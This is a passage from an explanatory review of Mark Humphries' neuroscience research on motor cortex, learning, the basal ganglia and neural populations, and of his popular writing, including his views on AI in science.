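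Humphries and colleagues tested the method on artificial networks of 400 nodes in four equal groups. When links inside a group were no more likely than links between groups, the method consistently found no groups, while two standard algorithms always found some. But the method succeeded only with a null model that matched the sparseness of the data. With the more usual null model, it also found groups in every random network, so the results still depend heavily on the user's choice of null model.

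They then analysed 14 real networks, including dolphin friendships, political blogs and the characters in *Les Misérables*. Community detection alone found groups in every network, but the spectral method found none among 4,063 co-authors at a computational neuroscience conference. Humphries and colleagues took this as a sign that the field lacks internal boundaries.

### Direction and speed in motor cortex

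Arm movements offered a more concrete way to study what a population's trajectory encodes. People and monkeys can reach in the same direction quickly or slowly, so if trajectories in motor cortex generate the movement, they must be able to set direction and speed separately. In *Motor Cortex Latent Dynamics Encode Spatial and Temporal Arm Movement Parameters Independently*, Colins Rodriguez, Perich and colleagues (2024) looked for this separation in 13 recordings, of 24 to 95 neurons each, from the primary motor and premotor cortex of three monkeys. The monkeys moved a cursor to four targets in turn, each of which appeared in an unpredictable place.

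The team sorted the reaches into eight directions and four durations, from 200 to 600 milliseconds, and averaged the neural activity for each combination. Between 3 and 11 dimensions accounted for 80 per cent of the variance. The neural trajectories for different directions started in the same place, separated, and came back together after the movement. The more two reaches differed in direction, the further apart their neural trajectories were.

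To test whether a slower reach follows a different path through this space or the same path more slowly, the team stretched the trajectories to a common length and measured how well they matched, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Reaches in the same direction but of different durations scored 0.64 on average, whereas reaches in different directions scored −0.33. Because neural activity is variable, even two sets of reaches with the same direction and duration scored only 0.72. A decoder that assumed a fixed path also predicted the durations of the trajectories well, with an average error of 9.5 per cent in primary motor cortex and 7.2 per cent in premotor cortex.

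This is good evidence that speed mostly changes how fast the population moves along its path, contrary to another recent study, which found that speed changes the path itself. This may not fully explain the effect of speed, since in 6 of the 13 recordings the match fell significantly short of the ceiling. The averages also came from only a few dozen neurons at a time, and they show activity that accompanies a movement but may not cause it.

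Colins Rodriguez and colleagues used a simulated network of 200 units to show that path and speed can be controlled separately. Changing how the input was distributed among the units changed the path, and changing how quickly the units responded changed the speed. It is still an open question what would adjust that responsiveness in a real motor cortex from one reach to the next.

### Learning, with and without a change in the brain

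Humphries also studied what happens to a population of neurons when an animal learns. Singh, Peyrache and Humphries (2019), in *Medial prefrontal cortex population activity is plastic irrespective of learning*, analysed recordings from four rats in a Y-shaped maze. The rats had to discover by trial and error whether the reward was in the right arm, the left arm, the lit arm or the unlit arm. Singh and colleagues compared 10 sessions in which a rat learned a rule with 17 in which its choices were stable throughout. Each session included sleep before and after training.

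They divided time into short bins and wrote a 1 for each neuron that fired in a bin and a 0 for each that did not. If only the first and third of four neurons fire, the "word" is 1010. They then compared how often each word occurred in the two periods of sleep. In the learning sessions, the frequencies changed by more than sampling error could explain, but they changed just as much in the stable sessions. Independent changes in how readily individual neurons fired accounted for almost all of the difference.

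The difference between the two kinds of session appeared when the team compared sleep with training. They measured the distance between two sets of word frequencies on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap) and calculated

convergence = (distance to earlier sleep − distance to later sleep) / (sum of the two distances).

In one learning session, the distance from activity in the maze was 0.34 for the earlier sleep and 0.26 for the later sleep, which gives a score of (0.34 − 0.26)/(0.34 + 0.26), or about 0.13. A positive score means that the later sleep resembled the training more closely. Scores were consistently positive in learning sessions when the bins were short, but had no consistent sign in stable sessions. The shift in the learning sessions also involved changes in how neurons' firing rates varied together, though not in the precise timing of their spikes.

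Prefrontal activity therefore seems to drift all the time, and learning gives the drift a direction. If researchers record neurons only while an animal is learning, some of the change they see would have happened anyway. The recordings do not show that the directed change stores the rule. An earlier analysis of the same task, *An ensemble code in medial prefrontal cortex links prior events to outcomes* (Maggi, Peyrache and Humphries, 2018), suggested that short-term memory was also involved. A particular pattern of activity returned after rewarded trials, but reliably only in sessions when the rats were first learning a rule.

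### Tracking a strategy trial by trial

These comparisons depend on knowing when a rat has learned, and the usual criterion, a long run of correct choices, can miss the start. Maggi, Hock and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking subjects' strategies in behavioural choice experiments at trial resolution*, introduced a method that estimates, after every choice, how likely the animal is to be using a given strategy. It keeps two running totals, s for choices that fit the strategy and f for choices that do not. After each trial it updates them:

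s becomes 0.9s + x

f becomes 0.9f + (1 − x)

where x is 1 if the latest choice fits the strategy and 0 if it doesn't. The factor of 0.9 makes old evidence fade. Without any prior preference, the most likely probability of the strategy is s/(s + f). The full calculation also gives the uncertainty of that estimate.

Suppose a rat turns right ten times and then starts turning left. For the strategy "go left", s is 0 and f is about 6.51 after the ten right turns. After the first left turn, s is 1 and f is 0.9 × 6.51, or 5.86, so the probability is 1/6.86, or about 0.15. After five left turns, s is 4.10, f is 3.85, and the probability is 0.52. A plain count would give 5/15, or 0.33, and would need 11 left turns to pass one half. If the rat had first turned right 100 times, the fading version would need 7 left turns to pass one half, and the plain count would need 101.

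Maggi and colleagues dated learning from the point where the probability of the correct strategy rose above chance and stayed there until the end of the session. Among 28 rats that learned to press levers, this put the learning of the first rule about 30 trials earlier than the original criterion had. For the second rule, the two criteria roughly agreed. Stricter versions that also required certainty did not date learning much earlier than the original, so the gain came from the lenient threshold. In the Y-maze experiments, there were 12 instances of learning by the new criterion and 10 by the original, so which sessions count as learning in studies like Singh's depends partly on the criterion used.

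The method can also track the strategies animals use while exploring. "Win-stay" means repeating a rewarded choice, and "lose-shift" means switching after an unrewarded one. In these rats the two strategies changed independently, though researchers often treat them as a pair. For instance, before a rat mastered a rule based on the light, it was already likely to switch its choice with respect to the light after a loss. Maggi and colleagues concluded that the rats had learned what mattered before their success rate showed it.

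In a separate task, 20 people had 30 chances to learn which of two symbols usually brought a gain and another 30 to learn which usually brought a loss. By the same criterion, 13 learned to choose the gain, but only 5 learned to avoid the loss.

The researcher has to decide which strategies to test, and similar strategies can be hard to tell apart. When a simulated agent used lose-shift, alternating between options still scored about 0.75. UKRI notes that a laboratory at Newcastle University is using the method to compare ordinary mice with mice that model autism.

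### Back to the basal ganglia

Humphries applied the same kind of arithmetic to an old problem, the wiring inside the striatum that the GPR model had left out. To see whether one neuron connects to another, experimenters stimulate the first and record from the second. Researchers usually publish the percentage of connected pairs without a measure of uncertainty. In *Bayesian Mapping of the Striatal Microcircuit Reveals Robust Asymmetries*, Cinotti and Humphries (2022) combined results from several studies of mice and calculated the range of connection rates compatible with each.

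In one study, D2 neurons connected to other projection neurons in 27 of 125 tests, and D1 neurons did so in 8 of 85. The estimated rates were 20 per cent for D2 (with a 95 per cent chance of lying between 14 and 27) and 9 per cent for D1 (between 5 and 16). A second laboratory's data showed a similar gap, so the conclusion that D2 neurons make about twice as many of these connections seems well supported. The evidence did not support the claim that either type is a preferred target, or a reported change in D1 connections in mice with a form of Huntington's disease.

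There was hardly any evidence about some connections. One study found no connections from a type of inhibitory interneuron to cholinergic interneurons, but it tested only three pairs, so the true rate could be as high as 60 per cent. The estimates for projection neurons depend partly on a starting assumption drawn from older studies. Cinotti and Humphries admitted they found no principled way to decide how much weight to give that assumption.

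Humphries (2025), in *The Computational Bottleneck of Basal Ganglia Output*, then questioned disinhibition, the central mechanism of the GPR model. In mice, about 200,000 D1 neurons in the striatum send signals to about 12,000 neurons in one of the main output nuclei. Those 12,000 must influence between 13 and 154 times as many neurons elsewhere, depending on how one counts the targets. If each output neuron can only be on or off, it is hard to see how they could control that many targets.

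Humphries proposed that each output neuron inhibits many targets with different strengths, and that its firing rate turns this whole pattern up or down. For example, suppose one output neuron inhibits target A at full strength and target B at half strength, while a second inhibits B at half strength and C at full strength. If both fire at 30 spikes a second, every target receives 30 units of inhibition. If the first drops to 10 and the second rises to 50, A, B and C receive 10, 30 and 50. Two neurons have then set three different levels, and the increase in firing was as important as the decrease. In a simulation of eye movements, 40 output neurons controlled a grid of 400 positions in this way, with one neuron for each row and one for each column.

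This would explain why many output neurons fire more during a movement. Humphries argued that theories based on disinhibition cannot explain it, which is a little unfair to the GPR model, in which diffuse excitation raises the output of the losing channels. A larger difference from those theories is that the output would not represent actions at all, only a pattern of inhibition whose meaning depends on the region that receives it. The proposal is therefore compatible with both the idea that the basal ganglia select actions and the rival idea that they control vigour.

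Existing experiments do not distinguish Humphries's theory from disinhibition. In mice, silencing the output fibres to the thalamus encourages licking and activating them stops it, as both accounts predict. Humphries suggested stimulating separate small groups of fibres instead, which should push the cortex into different states if he is right. His theory also predicts that individual output neurons fire in nearly the same way each time an animal repeats a movement, but he knew of no study that had measured this.

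## Writing for the public since 2016: The Spike, The Transmitter and views on brains and AI

Humphries launched The Spike in 2016 on Medium, a website that hosts essays, while he was a research fellow at Manchester. In *A review of the year in (systems) neuroscience, from The Spike*, he wrote that he started it because systems neuroscience, the study of how circuits of neurons produce perception and behaviour, is hard to keep up with and even harder for newcomers to enter.

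The publication, whose slogan is "The science of the brain, from the scientists of the brain", also publishes other writers. In an undated announcement, *"The Spike": the key stories about neuroscience, from neuroscientists*, Humphries highlighted three popular pieces. Ashley Juavinett discussed whether to do a PhD in neuroscience. Corey Maley described brains as analogue computers and disputed an earlier post on the site that had called the brain a computer because algorithms can describe what it does. The third piece was Humphries's own "not entirely serious future history of neuroscience".

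According to the same announcement, the publication had more than 400 unique visitors a day, from fields including AI and psychiatry as well as the general public. It reportedly had about 33,000 followers in February 2018, and over 45,000 followers and 750,000 reads by February 2021. The follower counts probably overstate the regular audience, since 400 visitors a day is about 1 per cent of either follower count.

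Humphries also reviews each year in neuroscience for the publication. He called his review of 2018 "mildly muddled". In *Review of 2025 in neuroscience*, he noted with some surprise that it was the tenth, which is consistent with one for every year since the publication began. He announced both reviews on a mailing list for computational neuroscientists, so part of the broad audience he wanted already worked in the field.

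### The book of 2021

In *The Spike: An Epic Journey Through the Brain in 2.1 Seconds*, Humphries tells the story of someone in an office seeing the last cookie in a box and reaching for it. Princeton University Press, which published the book in March 2021, describes it as the journey of a spike through this reaction. The route runs from the retina to the visual cortex, through circuits that identify and locate the object, and on to the prefrontal cortex, the basal ganglia, the motor cortex and the spinal cord. Each spike ends at the synapses of the neuron that fired it, so the journey takes many spikes and continues only if the next neuron fires too.

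Often it does not. Most spikes come to nothing, and Humphries gives these failures a chapter of their own. Another chapter deals with what he calls "dark neurons", cells that rarely fire at all. His estimate of the spikes in a human lifetime shows how quiet the cortex must be. Neurocritic (2021), in *Overview of 'The Spike'*, quotes it as "thirty-four billion billion cortical spikes". Shared among about 17 billion cortical neurons over 80 years, that is slightly less than one spike a second each, compared with about 60 for the output neurons of the basal ganglia. (Humphries later gave the figure as 34 billion in The Transmitter's *Imagining the ultimate systems neuroscience paper*, which would allow each neuron two spikes in a lifetime. He seems to have dropped a "billion".)

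Quiet neurons are easy to miss. The host of the podcast Brain Inspired recalls in *BI 234 Juan Gallego* (2026) that experimenters used to lower an electrode, listen for a neuron and skip any that seemed unrelated to the animal's task. Newer equipment records whatever neurons are near it, including those that earlier researchers would have skipped.

The boldest idea in the book concerns spikes that no outside event causes. Some neurons fire without any input, and others fire because neurons elsewhere in the brain keep exciting them. Most of the brain's activity does not seem to come from external stimuli, according to the notes to Brain Science's *Understanding Action Potentials (spikes) with Mark Humphries (BS 186)*, an interview released in July 2021.

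Humphries proposes that these spontaneous spikes predict what is about to happen in the world. Prediction would save time, because incoming signals would only have to confirm or correct activity already under way. But spontaneous activity doesn't necessarily predict anything. To support the proposal, experimenters would need to find spontaneous activity that changes with what an animal has reason to expect, and show that the animal perceives or reacts less well without it. Neurocritic, who had not yet read the whole book, wondered whether it would end in a new vision of the brain or "just another opinion on predictive coding theory". Predictive coding is the older idea that the brain constantly predicts its inputs and processes mainly the errors.

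Sean Noah, a neuroscientist who studies how psychedelics affect visual perception, wrote a long and favourable review for Knowing Neurons. He opens with one of his advisers, who refused to write popular science because it would mean writing "a book of lies". Noah partly agrees, saying that popular books turn conjecture and conflicting evidence into a tidy account. He thinks Humphries avoids the worst of this by including the uncertainties and giving enough technical detail to support the bold claims. He also enjoyed the informal vocabulary, in which synapses are "gaps" and the cortex is a layered cake.

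Noah warned that some background in biology would help, and ZME Science's reviewer agreed that newcomers would not always find the book easy. Neither reviewer examined whether spontaneous spikes are predictions, so their praise is mainly for the book's explanation of the field. According to the bookseller Abbey's, the book was also a finalist for a PROSE Award from the Association of American Publishers.

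Humphries discussed the book in a public talk and on several podcasts. The host of *Stimulating Brains* asked him whether the brain needs its cortex, prompted by Humphries's Twitter thread about experiments on rats without one. The question relates to his early work on the basal ganglia, since the GPR model covered how circuits beneath the cortex could choose between actions.

### What neuroscientists may never know

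Researchers have recorded single neurons mostly in animals, because placing electrodes in a brain requires surgery. In an April 2021 article for Slate, Humphries argued that ethics, rather than science, limits the study of the human brain. In the ending, which ArtsJournal reprinted without a byline, he worries that as the risks fall, researchers could slip without noticing from finding it unimaginable to record neurons in healthy people to thinking it necessary. He ends by asking, "How badly do we want to understand the human brain?"

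The warning about slipping is only partly convincing, because lower risk is a good reason to reconsider a ban on a risky procedure. But better electrodes alone can't settle the matter, because a healthy volunteer gets no medical benefit from an implant to offset whatever risk remains.

In 2025 Humphries wrote in The Transmitter about limits on neuroscience that would remain even without ethical restrictions. *The limits of neuroscience* sets out three conditions for a complete understanding of the brain: the amount to know is finite, scientists can get at it, and they can understand what they get. He gives reasons to doubt each one.

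He counters the first with an argument from the physicist David Deutsch. A good explanation has details that nobody can change without spoiling it. The Earth's tilt is a good explanation of the seasons, but a story about gods is not, because it would work equally well with different gods. We can always ask why the details of a good explanation are as they are, so the problems never run out. This may be true of science as a whole but not of neuroscience, because anyone who keeps asking why a neuron fires at a particular voltage will soon be asking about chemistry and physics.

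The second, more concrete doubt arises if explaining behaviour requires recording a large share of a person's neurons while stimulating many others, and only light can do both. Brain tissue scatters light, which blurs the signal. More light would heat the tissue and change the firing researchers wanted to observe, and lenses for the deeper regions would damage neurons as they were inserted.

For the third, Humphries turns to philosophers. Thomas Nagel argued that people can't know what it is like to be a bat. Colin McGinn argued that human minds may lack the concepts needed to explain human consciousness, just as an armadillo lacks the concepts for mathematics. But both arguments are about consciousness, and someone could accept them and still expect a full account of how a brain makes a hand reach for a cookie.

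Humphries then multiplies the three probabilities. Even if each condition has a 0.79 chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is 0.79 × 0.79 × 0.79, or about 0.49. The multiplication is valid if the conditions are independent, or if each probability already assumes that the earlier conditions hold. If the same facts tended to make all three true together, the combined chance could be as high as 0.79. The calculation shows how modest doubts can add up, but 0.79 is only an illustration.

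### Do neural populations exist?

Humphries's next column for The Transmitter, *The challenge of defining a neural population* (2025), is about the word "population", which he had used throughout his career. He argues that neuroscientists borrowed it from the study of people and animals, and that it does not fit neurons.

Humphries begins his argument by noting that a population needs a boundary. Officials can say that Melbourne had 5,350,705 people in 2024 only because they have agreed where Melbourne ends. For neurons, the boundary is usually set by what the equipment can record, which may be a few tens of neurons with a bundle of wires or hundreds of thousands with a microscope. He compares this to counting the people one happens to see from a helicopter.

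Physical boundaries, like the seas and mountains that separate animals, might be better, but they are rare at best in the brain because short chains of connections link any neuron to any other. For instance, the parts of the cortex that handle touch and movement have different names and slightly different gene activity, but synapses connect them directly in both directions.

That leaves boundaries based on the neurons' dynamics. Humphries suggests that two groups count as separate if each group's activity depends mostly on its own members and only weakly on the other group. Connected groups could still be nearly independent. For example, if a distant neuron responds only to the sum of the firing rates of neurons A and B, it isn't affected when A speeds up by 5 spikes a second and B slows down by 5, because the sum stays the same. If both speed up by 5, the sum rises by 10. Mathematicians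 call the set of changes that have no effect the null space. If a hundred neurons influenced another group through only three such sums, at least 97 of the hundred dimensions of their activity would lie in the null space.

These boundaries would move, for example in deep sleep, when neurons across many millimetres of cortex start to fall silent and become active together, and so lose any independence they had while the animal was awake. Humphries regards this as an advantage, because the definition follows the brain as it reorganises. But he concludes that such a group resembles a species more than a population, because it is defined by its inability to interact with other groups, and that the neural population is therefore a "convenient fiction" that probably does not exist.

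The last step does not follow. If researchers found groups of neurons that barely affected each other, those groups would exist whatever they were called. "Population" might even be a suitable name, since geneticists often treat two groups of one species as separate populations when few genes pass between them, even though their members could interbreed. This is closely parallel to Humphries's definition, which requires only that groups of neurons influence each other weakly, not that they be completely isolated.

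The essay does not pursue a better reason for doubt, which is that influence comes in degrees, so someone has to decide how weak it must be to mark a boundary. If the strength of influence between neurons varied smoothly, without obvious gaps, any cut-off would be arbitrary. Humphries acknowledges that neuroscientists have no established method for finding these boundaries, so nobody yet knows whether the gaps exist.

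The complaint about recording equipment is also weaker than it seems, because a sample of neurons can reveal a lot about a circuit whose neurons share a few signals. Humphries and his colleagues had recorded only about a tenth of the sea slug's pedal ganglion, and their model still forecast the firing of a nerve to the neck muscles. However, such a sample can't show where the circuit ends.

Other researchers also think the joint activity of neurons is the basic unit for explaining the brain. New Savanna's *The neuronal population is proper unity* (2021) reproduces the abstract of a review by Becket Ebitz and Benjamin Hayden, who describe a "population doctrine" that is catching up with the long-dominant focus on single neurons. The doctrine has most influenced research into movement, and they expect it to help explain cognition too.

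Juan Gallego, who studies movement at the Champalimaud Centre in Lisbon, goes further. He works on neural manifolds, the sets of activity patterns a group of neurons can produce given its wiring and the task. In his March 2026 interview with Brain Inspired, he said that manifolds are as real as chairs and tables, and that they influence what an animal does. He became interested in them through the experiment with monkeys and a cursor that Humphries had cited in 2020 to support the strong principle of dimension reduction. An essay in The Transmitter calls that experiment a causal demonstration that manifolds constrain neural activity.

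Gallego and his colleagues also found similar manifolds in different monkeys, and in different mice, and the manifolds were most alike in animals that moved in similar ways. This counts against the idea that manifolds are a fiction, because electrodes happen to pick up a different set of neurons in each animal, so patterns produced by the sampling should not match. Sceptics have asked Gallego whether the result is trivial, since similar movements might be expected to need similar activity.

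The claim that manifolds cause behaviour is harder to defend. If wiring limits the patterns a group of neurons can produce, the wiring may cause the behaviour and the manifold may only describe the limit. Gallego's evidence suggests that shared patterns are real, but it doesn't show which neurons belong to the group that produces them. Humphries could accept that the patterns are real and still say that nobody has found the group's boundary, which may not be exact.

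### Brains, artificial networks and AI

Humphries has written much more about brains than about AI, and most of his published writing on AI concerns its use in science. An earlier Medium essay, *Your Cortex Contains 17 Billion Computers* (2018), compares real neurons with artificial ones. Humphries presumably wrote it, but a Neatorama blog post of the same title quotes it without naming the author.

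The essay argues against the idea that a neuron simply adds up its inputs and fires if the total is high enough. That idea goes back to Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who showed in 1943 that networks of such all-or-nothing units could perform simple logic. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) traces many of today's most powerful AI systems to their work. But a real neuron's dendrites, the branches that collect its inputs, can produce spikes of their own. When enough inputs arrive together on one small stretch of branch, their combined effect is greater than the sum of their separate effects.

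For example, suppose a neuron has two branches with two inputs each. One active input on a branch adds 1, but two on the same branch add 4 instead of 2. If the neuron fires at 3, any two inputs on the same branch will make it fire, but one on each branch will not. A unit that only adds its inputs can't do this, whatever weight it gives each one. The two same-branch pairs contain the same four inputs as two pairs with one input from each branch, so in such a unit both sets of pairs have the same combined total, and the same-branch pairs can't both be above the threshold while the other two are both below it.

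However, a network of several simple units can do it easily. The essay is therefore making a claim about brains, that one real neuron can do the work of several artificial ones. The writer at Neatorama added that this explains why human brains are so much more powerful than any AI. That inference was poor even in 2018, because engineers can add more units, and it is weaker still now that artificial networks have become very capable without imitating dendrites.

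Humphries spent about five minutes discussing whether biological details matter for AI in Brain Inspired's *BI 102 Mark Humphries*, an April 2021 interview. The discussion followed a segment on computation in dendrites, but the show notes don't give his answer. Later developments suggest that AI can do without many of these details. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* credits neuroscience with several ideas used in AI, including storing information in the strength of connections, but adds that many of the recent developments behind AI's success moved away from the brain as a model. This doesn't make dendritic spikes less important for explaining the brain.

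Humphries gave his clearest published view of what AI can do in his column on the ultimate systems neuroscience paper, published in The Transmitter on 2 December 2024. He imagines scientists who have recorded every neuron in one person's brain from birth to death, along with everything the person did, saw and heard. They train TraGeDy Net, a network with 2 trillion weights, on half of that life. It predicts behaviour in the other half with an R² of 0.99, accounting for 99 per cent of the variation. A much simpler statistical method reaches 0.92, but nobody will notice this result in supplementary figure 131.

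The joke is about a common kind of inflated claim, in which researchers announce a deep network's score but play down how well a simpler method did. The network's advantage is larger than the joke suggests, because it leaves 1 per cent of the variation unexplained and the simpler method leaves 8 per cent. But neither score would show how the brain produced the behaviour.

Humphries's remedy for papers that nobody can read is also AI. Language models could already plot data, answer questions about a source and criticise a text, so he proposed replacing each paper with its data and a "paper-bot" that answers questions about them. Readers could ask for the main result or a comparison the authors had left out. He expected other bots to combine studies, and "artificial-intelligence scientists" to question the bots and assemble new knowledge from the answers. AI agents can now do much of this work,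 so the forecast looks less fanciful than it did in 2024.

Reliability is a harder problem for the proposal. Unlike a printed paper, which gives every reader the same words to check, a bot may answer two readers differently. The bot would also be a large network that few people understood, so readers would still need a way to check its answers against the data.

The 2025 column on the limits of neuroscience also ends with AI. Humphries writes that the past decade of AI, from face recognition to language generation, has shown that people can predict far more than they understand. He infers that neuroscientists may one day learn to fix or prevent any malfunction of the brain without fully understanding it. AI's progress since then supports the first claim more than the second. A model trained to predict behaviour from ordinary brain activity may fail once a doctor changes that activity, because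 its training data did not include the altered state. Humphries includes the effects of interventions among the things scientists could predict, but collecting the data would require intervening in people's brains, which would bring back the ethical problem he raised in Slate.
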